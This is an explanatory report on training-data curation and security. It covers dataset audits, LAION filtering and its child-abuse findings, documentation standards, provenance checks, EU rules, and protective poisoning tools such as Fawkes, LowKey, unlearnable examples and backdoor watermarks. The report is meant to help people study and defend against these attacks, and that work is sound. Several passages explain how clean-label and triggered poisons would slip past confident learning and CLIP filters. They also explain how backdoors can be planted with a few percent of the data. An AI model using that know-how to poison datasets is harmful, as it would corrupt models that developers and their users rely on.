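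Prabhu and Birhane also audited the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Only three of its classes are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but face-detection software found at least 101,070 people in 83,436 of its pictures, none of whom had consented. Prabhu and Birhane combined automatic scores with checks by hand and confirmed 62 pictures that were pornographic, voyeuristic or taken up women's skirts, in classes such as "bikini" and "miniskirt". They matched some of the women to real names with a commercial face-search site. The workers who built ImageNet could have removed such pictures, but they had only been asked to confirm that a picture contained the object in question, such as a miniskirt.

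In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of such criticisms, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) blame a culture in which developers take whatever data they can get. They quote one data scientist as saying, "if it is available to us, we ingest it".

### Choosing what people should label

Human attention limits all this work. People are "not getting faster nor cheaper", according to the workshop's programme. In active learning, the subject of Robert Nowak's talk *Dataset Curation via Active Learning* (2020), an algorithm therefore chooses what people label.

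*Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou, Nowak and colleagues, 2020) tested this on things that rarely appear in pictures. A simple classifier trains on a few labelled pictures and scores every unlabelled one. A person labels the most informative pictures, the classifier trains again, and the cycle repeats. One measure of how informative a picture would be is the entropy of the classifier's answer, which STRIP also uses to spot triggers. With two possible answers, entropy is highest when the classifier gives each a probability of 50%.

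The team trained classifiers for 450 ImageNet classes, each of which made up at most 0.2% of a pool of 639,906 pictures. For each class, they began with 5 labelled pictures of it and 95 of other things, then added 100 labels per round until they had 2,000, or 0.31% of the pool. They scored the classifiers by mean average precision, which is 1 if every classifier ranks all pictures of its class above all others. Active learning reached 0.695, almost the same as labelling the entire pool (0.699). Labelling 2,000 pictures chosen at random reached 0.436.

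Scoring every picture in every round takes too long for web-sized collections. Coleman and colleagues therefore considered only the nearest neighbours, in feature space, of pictures that already had labels. On ImageNet, this gave the same score with less than 7% of the pool examined. On 10 billion pictures from an internet company, it cut each round from several minutes on tens of thousands of processor cores to a few seconds on one machine, while precision fell only from 0.508 to 0.504. It worked less well for scattered concepts such as "meal" or "electric blue", whose pictures are less alike than pictures of monster trucks.

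Active learning reduces the labeling work, but it does not check the rest of the data. In the ImageNet test, people looked at one picture in 320 for each class. Entropy measures the classifier's uncertainty, so selecting pictures by entropy misses those the classifier gets wrong with confidence.

### When models do the curating

Models now do most of the selection for the largest datasets. Like LAION-400M, LAION-5B (released in 2022) is a list of picture addresses and captions. LAION took them from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and scored each pair with CLIP, the model that compares pictures with captions. It dropped the poor matches, about 90% of the total, and kept 5.85 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Other models score pictures for visual appeal or flag nudity. Developers of language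 models filter web pages in a similar way, with fixed rules and classifiers that estimate text quality.

In *LAION-5B* (2022), LAION's researchers warned that their filters were likely to miss harmful pictures and would remove some harmless ones. They tried to remove illegal pictures but only tagged those that might be offensive, so that users could decide whether to include them and researchers could study curation.

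*Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a study of hateful content in LAION's datasets, notes that nearly 30% of the English part of LAION-5B, or 700 million image-text pairs, were duplicates, which models can memorise and reproduce. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found sexual abuse images of children in the dataset. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of the model that rates LAION's pictures for beauty, puts the number at over a thousand.

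LAION took the dataset down in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. With the help of child-protection organisations, it had compared the dataset with over 16 million hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known illegal pictures and web addresses, and removed 2,236 links. Nobody had to look at the pictures, but this method would miss any abuse images that had not already been found and recorded.

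DataComp's CommonPool, meant as a follow-up to LAION-5B, came from the same web archive and went through many of the same steps. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of CommonPool's personal data, says that the two datasets overlap substantially. The CLIP filter, which measures whether a caption fits its image, was also trained on web data and may add bias. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), which examines what CLIP keeps and drops in DataComp, cites examples by Birhane and colleagues in which a racist or misogynist description would pass the filter while a reasonable one would not.

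Some curators now combine several checks. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024), which presents a dataset of detailed picture descriptions, used a nudity classifier, compared a sample with known abuse images, and passed everything through Google's Gemini, which blocks certain harmful content. When the checks disagreed, the curators thought a false alarm was the more likely explanation. Outsiders can audit these datasets because they are public. Stability AI disclosed that early versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, were trained on LAION data, but it describes the sources of a 2024 version only as "a wide variety of data".

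### Would the same checks catch an attacker?

Confident learning and CLIP filtering look for examples whose content doesn't match their label or caption, so they should be most useful against an attacker who changes only labels. Jha and colleagues planted their backdoor by changing 2% of CIFAR-10's training labels, nearly four times the error rate that Northcutt and colleagues found in its test set. A curator who ran confident learning might well notice the excess.

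A clean-label poison has no such mismatch. If picture A in the table above were a slightly altered dog from a *Witches' Brew* attack, it would look like a dog, have features similar to those of other dogs, and be labelled "dog". The model would also predict "dog", so nobody would check the picture. A model might flag a feature-collision poison, because its features resemble those of another class. The nearest-neighbour filter of Peri and colleagues flagged poisons in much the same way, but it then deleted them. In label checking, people review the flagged pictures, and they would see a dog labelled "dog" and put it back.

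Even mislabelled poisons can escape detection if they carry a trigger, because the model that checks the labels is trained on the same dataset. If an attacker adds 100 such pictures to CIFAR-10, each of the four models in confident learning trains on about 75 of them, roughly the number Turner and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. Each model would then probably give the remaining 25 the attacker's label, so confident learning would not flag them. A curator could avoid this by checking the labels with a model trained on trusted data. These arguments follow from how the methods work, and an experiment might find that some poisons leave other traces.

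CLIP filtering should work better against the simplest attack on captioned pictures, which pairs a picture with an unrelated caption, such as a dog with a caption about basketball. But the filter has to run on the same copies of the pictures that the victim will train on, because an attacker who buys an expired domain can replace a picture that has already passed.

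## What do documentation, consent and provenance records show about a dataset?

Label checks and filters examine the examples in a dataset but do not show who collected them, whether the people in them consented, or whether the file has changed since its release. By 2020, several groups had proposed that dataset makers record this information in a standard form.

### A datasheet for a set of faces

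Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for datasets. Their datasheet has about 50 questions on a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. They recommend that dataset makers read all the questions before collecting anything, while they can still change their plans. When product teams at two technology companies tried an early draft, they tended to skip the separate section of legal and ethical questions. Gebru and colleagues therefore moved these questions into the other sections.

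"Datasheets for Datasets" includes an example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 collection from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Researchers use the collection to test whether software can tell if two photographs show the same person.

| Question | Answer in the datasheet |
|---|---|
| What does it contain? | 13,233 photographs of faces, labelled with names |
| Where did they come from? | News articles on the web; the names came from the captions |
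| Are there errors? | A few wrongly matched pairs, and perhaps others due to wrong captions |
| Who is in it? | 77.5% male, 83.5% White, 1.57% aged 20 or under |
| Was there an ethics review? | Unknown |
| Did the people consent? | No; the pictures were already public |
| What should nobody use it for? | High-stakes tasks such as law enforcement |

A developer can learn from the datasheet that a high score on the dataset is little evidence of how well a system recognises children. But Gebru and colleagues had to compile the answers from published sources, which is probably why several are "unknown". The datasheet also gives the number of people as 5,749 in one place and 5,649 in another. The first must be right, since 1,680 people with several pictures and 4,069 with one add up to 5,749. One question covers sensitive data, with biometric data as an example, but the answer is only that nothing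 is confidential because the pictures came from news stories, even though named faces are what a face-recognition system needs.

A datasheet is its author's statement of what a dataset contains, which others can compare with the data. Gebru and colleagues did not intend it as proof.

### A label for a particular use

*The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022), first presented at a NeurIPS workshop, starts from feedback on an earlier label. Data scientists had said that they usually came to a dataset with a purpose in mind and wanted to know about problems with using it for that purpose, rather than browse general information.

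The new label is an interactive web page with three panes. The first gives an overview. In the second, the user picks an intended use and a type of prediction and sees the relevant warnings, coloured to show whether a remedy is known. The third has longer answers to questions, many of them taken from datasheets. The prototype covered the COVID Tracking Project's figures for American states, and the team was also working on labels for New York housing complaints and pictures of melanomas.

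This design is easier to use than a long form, but someone has to anticipate each use. A label can also go out of date when the data changes, and the team cannot label a private dataset without access to it. Chmielinski and colleagues worried that a future label might help someone make a flawed dataset look respectable.

Security was largely missing from the documentation standards. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, proposed adding four questions to datasheets:

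- Does the dataset's purpose make it a more likely target?
- Did the makers take measures against attacks?
- Has anyone attacked it successfully before?
- Will there be security updates?

Appel concedes that public answers might help attackers, and that the person filling in the form may not know the answers. For example, a dataset maker who has not noticed a poisoning attack will honestly but wrongly answer "no" to the third question.

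### Who fills in the forms?

The largest count of dataset documentation comes from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, which gives dataset makers a template called a dataset card. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, found that 30.9% of its 24,065 datasets had a card with any text in March 2023, but those with cards accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had filled in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. The section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards.

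A developer worried about poisoning would first want to know who produced the source data, but this information is also scarce. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found it documented in only 18% of 321 sampled cards.

Encouragement from conferences may improve dataset documentation. NeurIPS opened a track for dataset papers in 2021 and recommended datasheets and similar frameworks. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) reports that 65% of the track's papers stated limits on how far the data generalises, compared with 8% of papers in data journals. The two groups of authors work in different fields, so the recommendation is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

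In 2026, NeurIPS requires every dataset submission to include a file in Croissant, a machine-readable documentation format, including its fields on responsible use. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) examined 602 dataset papers and found information for an average of 19.2 of Croissant's 30 fields. Nearly all the papers gave the dataset's name and creator, but fewer than a quarter gave the period of collection. These figures are approximate, because a language model extracted the information and people checked it for only 102 papers.

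Arda and colleagues want models to draft documentation files because Hugging Face has over 500,000 public datasets, too many for people to document by hand. Gebru and colleagues had opposed automation because they wanted dataset makers to think as they answered the questions. A model that works from the finished paper is used too late to prompt that thinking, and it cannot supply facts that the makers left out.

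There is much less evidence on whether anyone reads the documents. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) say in their position paper *Datasheets Aren't Enough* that dataset users rarely do, but they offer no measurement. They also complain that conferences enforce their rules unevenly and that open-ended forms give reviewers no way to score quality.

Even careful documentation may omit important details. Paullada and colleagues describe an attempt to rebuild ImageNet by following its published procedure. The new pictures differed statistically from the old ones, largely because of how many workers had to agree to accept a picture.

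### Faces collected without consent

Liz O'Sullivan of Arthur AI, a company that monitors models, gave the workshop talk *Don't Steal Data* (2020). The programme has no abstract for it, but the title fits a dispute at the time over face datasets that researchers had built from personal photographs on Flickr and other sites without the knowledge of the people pictured.

In 2019, Microsoft and Duke University removed two of the best-known collections from their official sites. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M held about 10 million web photographs of some 100,000 people, and Duke's DukeMTMC held video of people walking across its campus. MIT withdrew Tiny Images in 2020.

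Withdrawing MS-Celeb-1M stopped the official downloads but did not remove existing copies. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* noted in November 2020 that people were still downloading it from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site. Datasets that other researchers had made from it also remained online. Many dataset creators allow only non-commercial research, but they cannot enforce this once others have the files.

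Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied nearly 1,000 papers that involved MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC or Labeled Faces in the Wild, and found that derived datasets were very common. Narayanan writes in Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* that at least 20 datasets extend Labeled Faces in the Wild. A person whose picture was removed from the original would still be in any copies made earlier. According to a summary of the study in *Multimodal datasets* (2021), published papers had used withdrawn datasets hundreds of times within months of their withdrawal.

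Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have declined. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects that used the dataset in December 2022, where an earlier study had found 21. But a web search for the dataset's name would miss any project that used a derived dataset under another name.

*Multimodal datasets* argues against withdrawing a dataset as a remedy, because withdrawal also stops outsiders from auditing the data. A more modest step is to leave a notice where the dataset used to be. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) gives the example of Papers with Code, a research website whose page for Tiny Images warned people not to use the dataset.

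*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) examined the documentation of 114 datasets that contain human voices and found that only a few covered consent, privacy and harmful content. Dataset makers who recruited people directly or through crowdsourcing were more likely to mention these matters than those who scraped the web. People may have consented even if the documentation doesn't mention it, and Hutiri and colleagues stress that a statement about consent does not prove that people gave it.

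The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the sources and licences of training data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and often gave the wrong one for the rest. A later audit, presented in 2025, covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the material in the widely used ones came from sources that restricted commercial use. A developer who reads only the dataset's licence could easily miss those restrictions.

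### Unchanged, authentic or honest?

A developer who downloads a dataset may want to know that the file has not changed since its release, that it came from the stated source, and that nobody deliberately falsified its content before release. Each can be true without the others.

A checksum shows whether a file has changed. It is a short code that a hash function, such as SHA-256, computes from every byte of the file. The dataset's maker publishes the code, and the user computes it again after downloading. If a single pixel has changed, the codes will differ. In a dataset of links, a mismatch does not necessarily mean an attack, because a website that resizes a picture also changes its checksum.

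An intruder who can replace a dataset file may also be able to replace the checksum beside it. A digital signature protects against this because the dataset's maker signs the checksum with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A provenance record adds the dataset's history, such as where each example came from and who labelled it. An unsigned record is only as reliable as the person who wrote it, and even a valid signature gives no protection if somebody has stolen the secret key.

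Suppose a hospital releases 50,000 X-rays with a signature and posts a checksum on its website. The table shows three ways a developer could end up with poisoned data.

| What happened | Does the checksum match? | Is the signature valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the copy on another download site | No | No |
| An intruder replaced both the file and the checksum on the hospital's website | Yes | No |
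| An employee added 75 poisoned X-rays before the release | Yes | Yes |

In the third case, the checksum and signature only confirm that the dataset, including the poisons, arrived unchanged. A detailed provenance record would not have stopped the employee either, but it could help with the clean-up. If the record names the person who added each X-ray, the hospital can remove everything the employee added.

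Medical datasets seldom have such records. *VIDS* (2026), which proposes a standard for medical images, gave four well-known collections an average of 0.4 out of 5 for provenance. Three of them did not record how any individual annotation was made. The collections predate the standard, so their makers could not have known about it.

Accidental errors also pass the same checks. Versions of the Iris dataset, a collection of flower measurements, circulated for years with different values for some flowers. Checksums would have shown that two researchers had different files, but not which file had the right measurements.

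A retracted paper in a dataset may be an exact copy from the journal named in its record and still report false findings. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that about 12,229 of 38,422 retracted papers, or one in three, were in peS2o, a collection of academic papers for training language models. In a checked sample of the papers found, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection.

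### Official guidance and the law

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to track provenance, verify checksums and sign changes to their data, and it discusses poisoning through expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits. It also advises them to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before using it, which is the hardest part of the advice to follow because no known filter catches every kind of poison.

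NIST, the US standards institute, published a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks, *AI 100-2*, in March 2025. It distinguishes targeted poisoning and backdoors from untargeted poisoning, which it calls "availability" poisoning. It also covers attackers who tamper with the model itself. The taxonomy gives companies and regulators a shared vocabulary but is not binding.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to document how they collected their data and where it came from. The data must also be "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning "where appropriate". The Act leaves the choice of curation and security methods to technical standards and developers.

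The 2024 text applied both articles to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so the original date may not hold.

Different dates apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2025, companies that release a new one have had to publish a summary of its training content. For models already on the market before then, the deadline is 2 August 2027. These summaries may show whether a company used a certain large source, but they are too coarse to reveal a few hundred poisoned documents.

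### Private data that only guides the selection

These records describe the data a model learns from, but private data can also influence a model without being in its training set. For example, a hospital might use a few hundred confidential scans to pick similar pictures from a public collection, then train only on the public pictures. This looks safe because the model never processes a patient's scan.

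Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *Curation Leaks*, showed that it is not. One common method gives each public picture $x$ a score equal to its similarity to the closest private picture:

$$s(x)=\max_j\;\cos\bigl(\phi(x),\phi(t_j)\bigr)$$

Here $t_j$ are the private pictures and $\phi$ gives a picture's features. Suppose a public picture has a similarity of 0.9 to Anna's scan and at most 0.6 to anyone else's. A published score of 0.9 then shows that Anna's scan was in the private set, while a score of 0.6 shows that it was not. The attacker must already have a copy of the scan, but its presence in the set may be confidential, for instance if every patient in the set had the same disease.

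Publishing only the list of selected pictures still revealed members of the private set. Many private pictures, including 98% of those in one medical dataset, were safe from these attacks because they were not the closest match for any public picture. Removing the exposed pictures caused others to become exposed.

If the hospital releases only the finished model, the attacker can poison the public data by adding a picture that resembles Anna's scan but has an unrelated caption, such as one about ratatouille. The selection method will probably pick this picture only if Anna's scan is in the private set. If the picture is selected, the model learns a faint link between such pictures and ratatouille, which the attacker can measure from the model's answers.

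In the most successful test of this attack, which used 100 private satellite photographs, Wahdany and colleagues identified 21.4% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the other pictures as private. They first confirmed that five such planted pictures left a measurable trace in a model trained on up to a million examples. After that, they only checked whether the selection method had picked the planted pictures, instead of training a model for every test.

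A second method, which averages the influence of all the private pictures, leaked less when the private set was large but remained vulnerable when it was small. Small private sets are the usual reason for selecting public data this way. Adding differentially private noise to the selection protected both methods. In a test of the closest-match method with 1,000 private pictures, moderate noise cut the share that the attacker identified from 98.4% to 1.1%, about the same as guessing. Wahdany and colleagues leave open how much the noise reduces the quality of the selected data.

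## Can data owners use poisoning to protect their data?

Licences and consent rules do little against a company that scrapes data anyway. Some papers at the NeurIPS workshop therefore used poisoning techniques to protect data owners. A person can alter photographs before posting them, so that a face-recognition system learns the wrong face for that person. The owner of a dataset can make it useless for training, or mark it so that it leaves evidence in any model trained on it.

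### Fawkes and LowKey

A face-recognition system keeps a gallery of photographs labeled with names and converts each photograph into features. When it receives a new picture, for example from a security camera, it looks for the gallery photographs with the closest features.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, presented a tool that corrupts the gallery. For a user called Alice, the tool picks another person whose face has very different features. It then looks for a small change $\delta$ to each photograph $x$ of Alice that moves its features towards those of a photograph $x_T$ of the other person:

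$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\phi(x_T)-\phi(x+\delta)\|\quad\text{where the visible change stays below a limit}$$

Fawkes also uses feature collision, but it is meant to cause a wrong answer on every future picture of Alice, whereas Shafahi and colleagues wanted one on a single picture. If a system's only photographs of her are altered, it links her name to the wrong region of feature space. An unaltered picture of her is then closer to some third person's pictures, so the system gives that person's name.

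Shan and colleagues reported complete protection against the commercial services of Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, but they tested these services with 82 photographs of one co-author. Protecting fully against all three also required a feature extractor trained to resist small changes. With an ordinary extractor, protection was 100% against Microsoft, 34% against Amazon and 0% against Face++.

LowKey, from the Maryland group, has no other person to imitate. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, push a photograph's features as far as possible from where they started, in four networks $f_i$ at once:

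$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\Bigl(\|f_i(x)-f_i(x')\|^2+\|f_i(x)-f_i(G(x'))\|^2\Bigr)-\alpha\,D(x,x')$$

Here $G$ blurs the altered picture $x'$ so that the protection still works after smoothing, and $D$ measures how different the two pictures look. The calculation includes the step in which a recogniser finds and crops the face.

Cherepanova and colleagues protected the gallery photographs of 100 people in a collection of 530 celebrities. For Amazon's service, they added a million pictures of other people. The table shows how often each service recognised the protected people in new, unaltered photographs.

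| Service and test | Unaltered gallery | Gallery altered by Fawkes | Gallery altered by LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, best match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among 50 best matches | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, best match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The middle row matters because police often work from a list of suspects. Cherepanova and colleagues were testing a competitor's tool, Fawkes, but they used its own code at the strongest setting. They point out that Fawkes's original test had a gallery of only 50 photographs. They trained LowKey's networks on MS-Celeb-1M, the withdrawn collection of faces gathered without consent.

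### Why the protection expires

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) objected that a user alters a photograph only once, before posting it, while a company that scrapes it can retrain its recogniser for years. The user can't change the scraped copy, so the alteration has to work against every future model for as long as the user's face stays recognisable.

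The company can wait for a newer recogniser. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and both its original version and an update from April 2021 failed against MagFace, a recogniser published in March 2021. LowKey still worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces. Updating the tool did not protect old pictures either. The new Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on one recogniser, but only 6% if half of a user's photographs still had the old protection.

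The tools are public, so a company that does not want to wait can use them to train a recogniser that resists them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the tools on photographs of celebrities and trained a recogniser to give the altered and unaltered versions the same name. Before this training, the tools raised the error rate for protected users from 8% to between 55% and 77%. Afterwards, the recogniser made no more errors on protected users than on anyone else. A separate classifier could also detect altered photographs almost perfectly, which might draw attention to the people using the tools.

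Their tests used tidy datasets with one protected user at a time, which probably made the company's task easier, but the argument about timing does not depend on those details. The protection also failed if the gallery contained even one unaltered photograph of the user, and most people already have some online. Shan and colleagues had reported over 80% protection with half the photographs unaltered, but that required a second, fake identity to help confuse the recogniser.

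### Data that teaches a model nothing

A dataset's owner can alter every example in it. In *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) did this by adapting gradient matching from *Witches' Brew*. They aligned the gradient of the altered dataset with that of a reversed loss, $-\log(1-p_y)$, which falls as the probability $p_y$ of the correct label falls. Ordinary training on the altered images therefore pushes the model towards wrong answers on clean ones. Changing pixel values by at most 8 out of 255 reduced the accuracy of a network trained on ImageNet from 65.7% to 37.6%. Outlier filters don't defeat this method, because every example is altered.

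Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, did nearly the opposite and made the training loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\bigl(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\bigr)$$

An example that the model already fits produces almost no gradient, as the clear speed-limit sign did in the sticker example. The added noise $\delta_i$ makes every picture this easy to fit, so the model learns the noise and little about the objects. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 95% to 20%.

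Few owners control a whole training set, however. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of the pictures, accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 84.3% for a model trained on the clean 20% alone. The altered pictures contributed little, as their owner wanted, but they didn't harm a developer who included them. The method in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) is more of a deterrent, because adding its altered examples to the clean half of a dataset lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 69.7%.

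Poisoning also protects faces only partly. In a training set with more than 10,000 people, Huang and colleagues protected 50, whom the model then recognised only 16% of the time. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), a second method by Fowl's group, cut this to 8%. But Huang and colleagues' model could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned good facial features from everybody else.

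### JPEG compression and other remedies

The noise works as a shortcut, a simple pattern that predicts the label better than the object does. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) showed that even artificial patterns, made without a model, have this effect if a linear classifier can separate them. A developer can therefore try to destroy the pattern before training. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, as reported in *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024).

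| Training method | Unaltered data | Noise of Huang and colleagues | Second method of Fowl's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 10.1% | 25.9% |
| Mixup | 95.0% | 16.8% | 40.5% |
| Pictures turned grey | 92.8% | 69.3% | 26.4% |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 90.9% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Adversarial training | 84.2% | 84.3% | 83.6% |

Adversarial training, here meaning training on pictures with the most confusing small changes an algorithm can find, removes the protection completely but lowers accuracy by ten points, even on unaltered data. JPEG compression, which most photographs go through anyway, works nearly as well with a smaller loss of accuracy. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) still reports an average accuracy gain of 38% from compression across four kinds of protected data. The paper's own protective noise withstood compression much better when the method for calculating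 it included a simulated compression step.

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) proposed noise that survives adversarial training. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023), Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues learned from data with that noise after changing a few training settings. They also found a method that needs less computation and works on patterns that are the same throughout a class. They first train a linear classifier on the altered pictures. The classifier mostly learns the added patterns, so they then subtract from each picture whatever lies along the directions it learned. Three of the team had co-written the paper by Fowl and colleagues.

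A model with low accuracy may still have learned useful features. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on protected data and retrained only the last layer, using 5,000 clean pictures. For one kind of protection, accuracy rose to 70%, compared with 36% for a network with random features. For the noise of Huang and colleagues, it reached only 34–40%, so that noise had prevented the networks from learning most of the useful features.

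Most developers now start from a pretrained model, which can already recognize objects such as birds and is therefore less likely to rely on the noise as a shortcut. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10 pictures with the noise of Huang and colleagues. It reached 61.8% accuracy, compared with 84.1% after fine-tuning on unaltered pictures. Their own method, which ties the noise to wrong labels, lowered accuracy to 14.4%. The new method does not protect pictures already published with the older noise, for the reason Radiya-Dixit and colleagues gave.

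Other work tries to spare legitimate users. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a scheme in which a company adds protective noise to a dataset before releasing it and gives licensed users a key to remove the noise. *Train in Vain* (2026) protects computer code by inserting fragments that run without changing what the program does. Altering 10% of a dataset was enough to make fine-tuning on it largely pointless, and all the code still compiled and worked.

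### Proving that a model used the data

Data owners who can't prevent others from training on their data may instead look for evidence that it happened. In the workshop paper *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) plant an ordinary backdoor in a dataset before its release, using 5% of the pictures. To check a suspect model, the owner takes 100 other pictures and tests whether adding the trigger raises the probability the model assigns to the backdoor's label by more than 0.5 on average.

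At a significance level of 5%, the test identified every watermarked model. But Li and colleagues give no results for models trained on other data, so they did not measure the test's false positive rate. That rate is probably low, since a small patch should rarely raise a probability that much. The watermark also leaves every permitted user with a backdoored model, which anyone who learns the trigger can exploit. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) reduces this risk by making the model's output on the trigger unpredictable, and *Did You Train on My Dataset?* (2023) avoids the false labels.

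Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, designed a mark with a known false-positive rate. The test works as follows:

1. For each class, the owner draws a secret random direction $u$ in feature space.
2. The owner changes some pictures of that class almost invisibly, so that their features move along $u$. The labels stay correct.
3. Someone trains a model. Its last layer has a list of weights $w$ for each class, which training builds up from the features of that class's pictures. Marked pictures pull $w$ towards $u$.
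4. The owner computes the cosine similarity of $u$ and $w$.
5. The owner compares it with chance. If the model never saw the marked pictures, $u$ is unrelated to $w$, and the similarity varies around 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. The p-value is the probability that such a model would score at least as high.
6. The owner combines the p-values of all $k$ classes into $Z=-2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p_i$. For an innocent model, $Z$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom, which gives one p-value for the whole dataset.

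Suppose a network has 512 features, so that the standard deviation of the similarity is 0.044. A similarity of 0.057 in one class has a p-value of about 0.1, which is weak evidence. If ten classes all score 0.057, $Z$ is 46 and the combined p-value is about 0.0008. An owner who accuses only when the p-value is below 0.001 will wrongly accuse one innocent model in a thousand. Owners who test thousands of models need a stricter threshold.

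A network trained from scratch has its own feature space, so the owner first uses unmarked pictures to fit a linear map between that space and the one used for marking. With 1% of ImageNet marked, the p-value for a ResNet-18 was about 0.0001, and accuracy hardly changed. For VGG-16, which has a different architecture, it was 0.007. Sablayrolles and colleagues also tested two public models that had not been trained on marked data. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.51, neither low enough to suggest marking, though two models are too few to confirm the false-positive rate. If the owner can see only the model's outputs, the owner has to mark about 20% of the data. The method also assumes that nobody tries to remove the mark, and they expect that an analysis of the features would reveal the secret direction.

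Dataset inference, which Maini, Yaghini and Papernot presented at the workshop, doesn't require the owner to mark the data, so it can also be used for data that is already public. A model's predictions tend to have slightly higher confidence on examples it trained on. The owner measures this confidence on many examples from the dataset and on similar examples that the model cannot have trained on, then tests whether the averages differ. Even a small difference can be statistically significant across many examples, though a single example provides almost no evidence.

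### The same tests on language models

For language models, finding the comparison examples is the hard part. If an owner compares old articles with articles written after the model's training, the two sets also differ in topics and vocabulary, and the owner may mistake these differences for evidence of training. Maini and colleagues adapted dataset inference to language models in 2024, but they still needed unseen text of the same kind as the suspect text. Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in the same year that without such a comparison, nobody can know the false-positive rate. They recommended planting randomly chosen text in advance, so that the distribution of results expected by chance is known, as it is with the secret direction in radioactive data.

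Watermarked text can also help show that a model was trained on it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a test in which the open model Llama 2 wrote sample instructions and answers. At each step, a secret rule based on the two preceding tokens put a quarter of the vocabulary on a "green" list, and the generator favoured those tokens. A second model fine-tuned on the answers also came to favour them. A model not trained on watermarked text should choose green tokens about 25% of the time, so 310 in 1,000 would have a p-value of around 0.00001. A survey, *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking* (2024), gives roughly this level as an example of strong evidence. The method suits an AI company that suspects a rival of training on its model's answers. It is little use to novelists, because a secret rule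 would have to influence their choice of words.

### Nightshade and LightShed

Artists object to image generators learning from their work without permission. In January 2024, the University of Chicago group behind Fawkes released Nightshade, which alters pictures so that a generator trained on enough of them learns the wrong meaning of a word. It might draw a cat when a user asks for a dog. Nightshade is meant to raise the cost of scraping without permission until paying for a licence becomes the better choice, so it can succeed without protecting any particular picture. The group's other tool for artists, Glaze, is meant to stop generators from imitating an individual artist's style.

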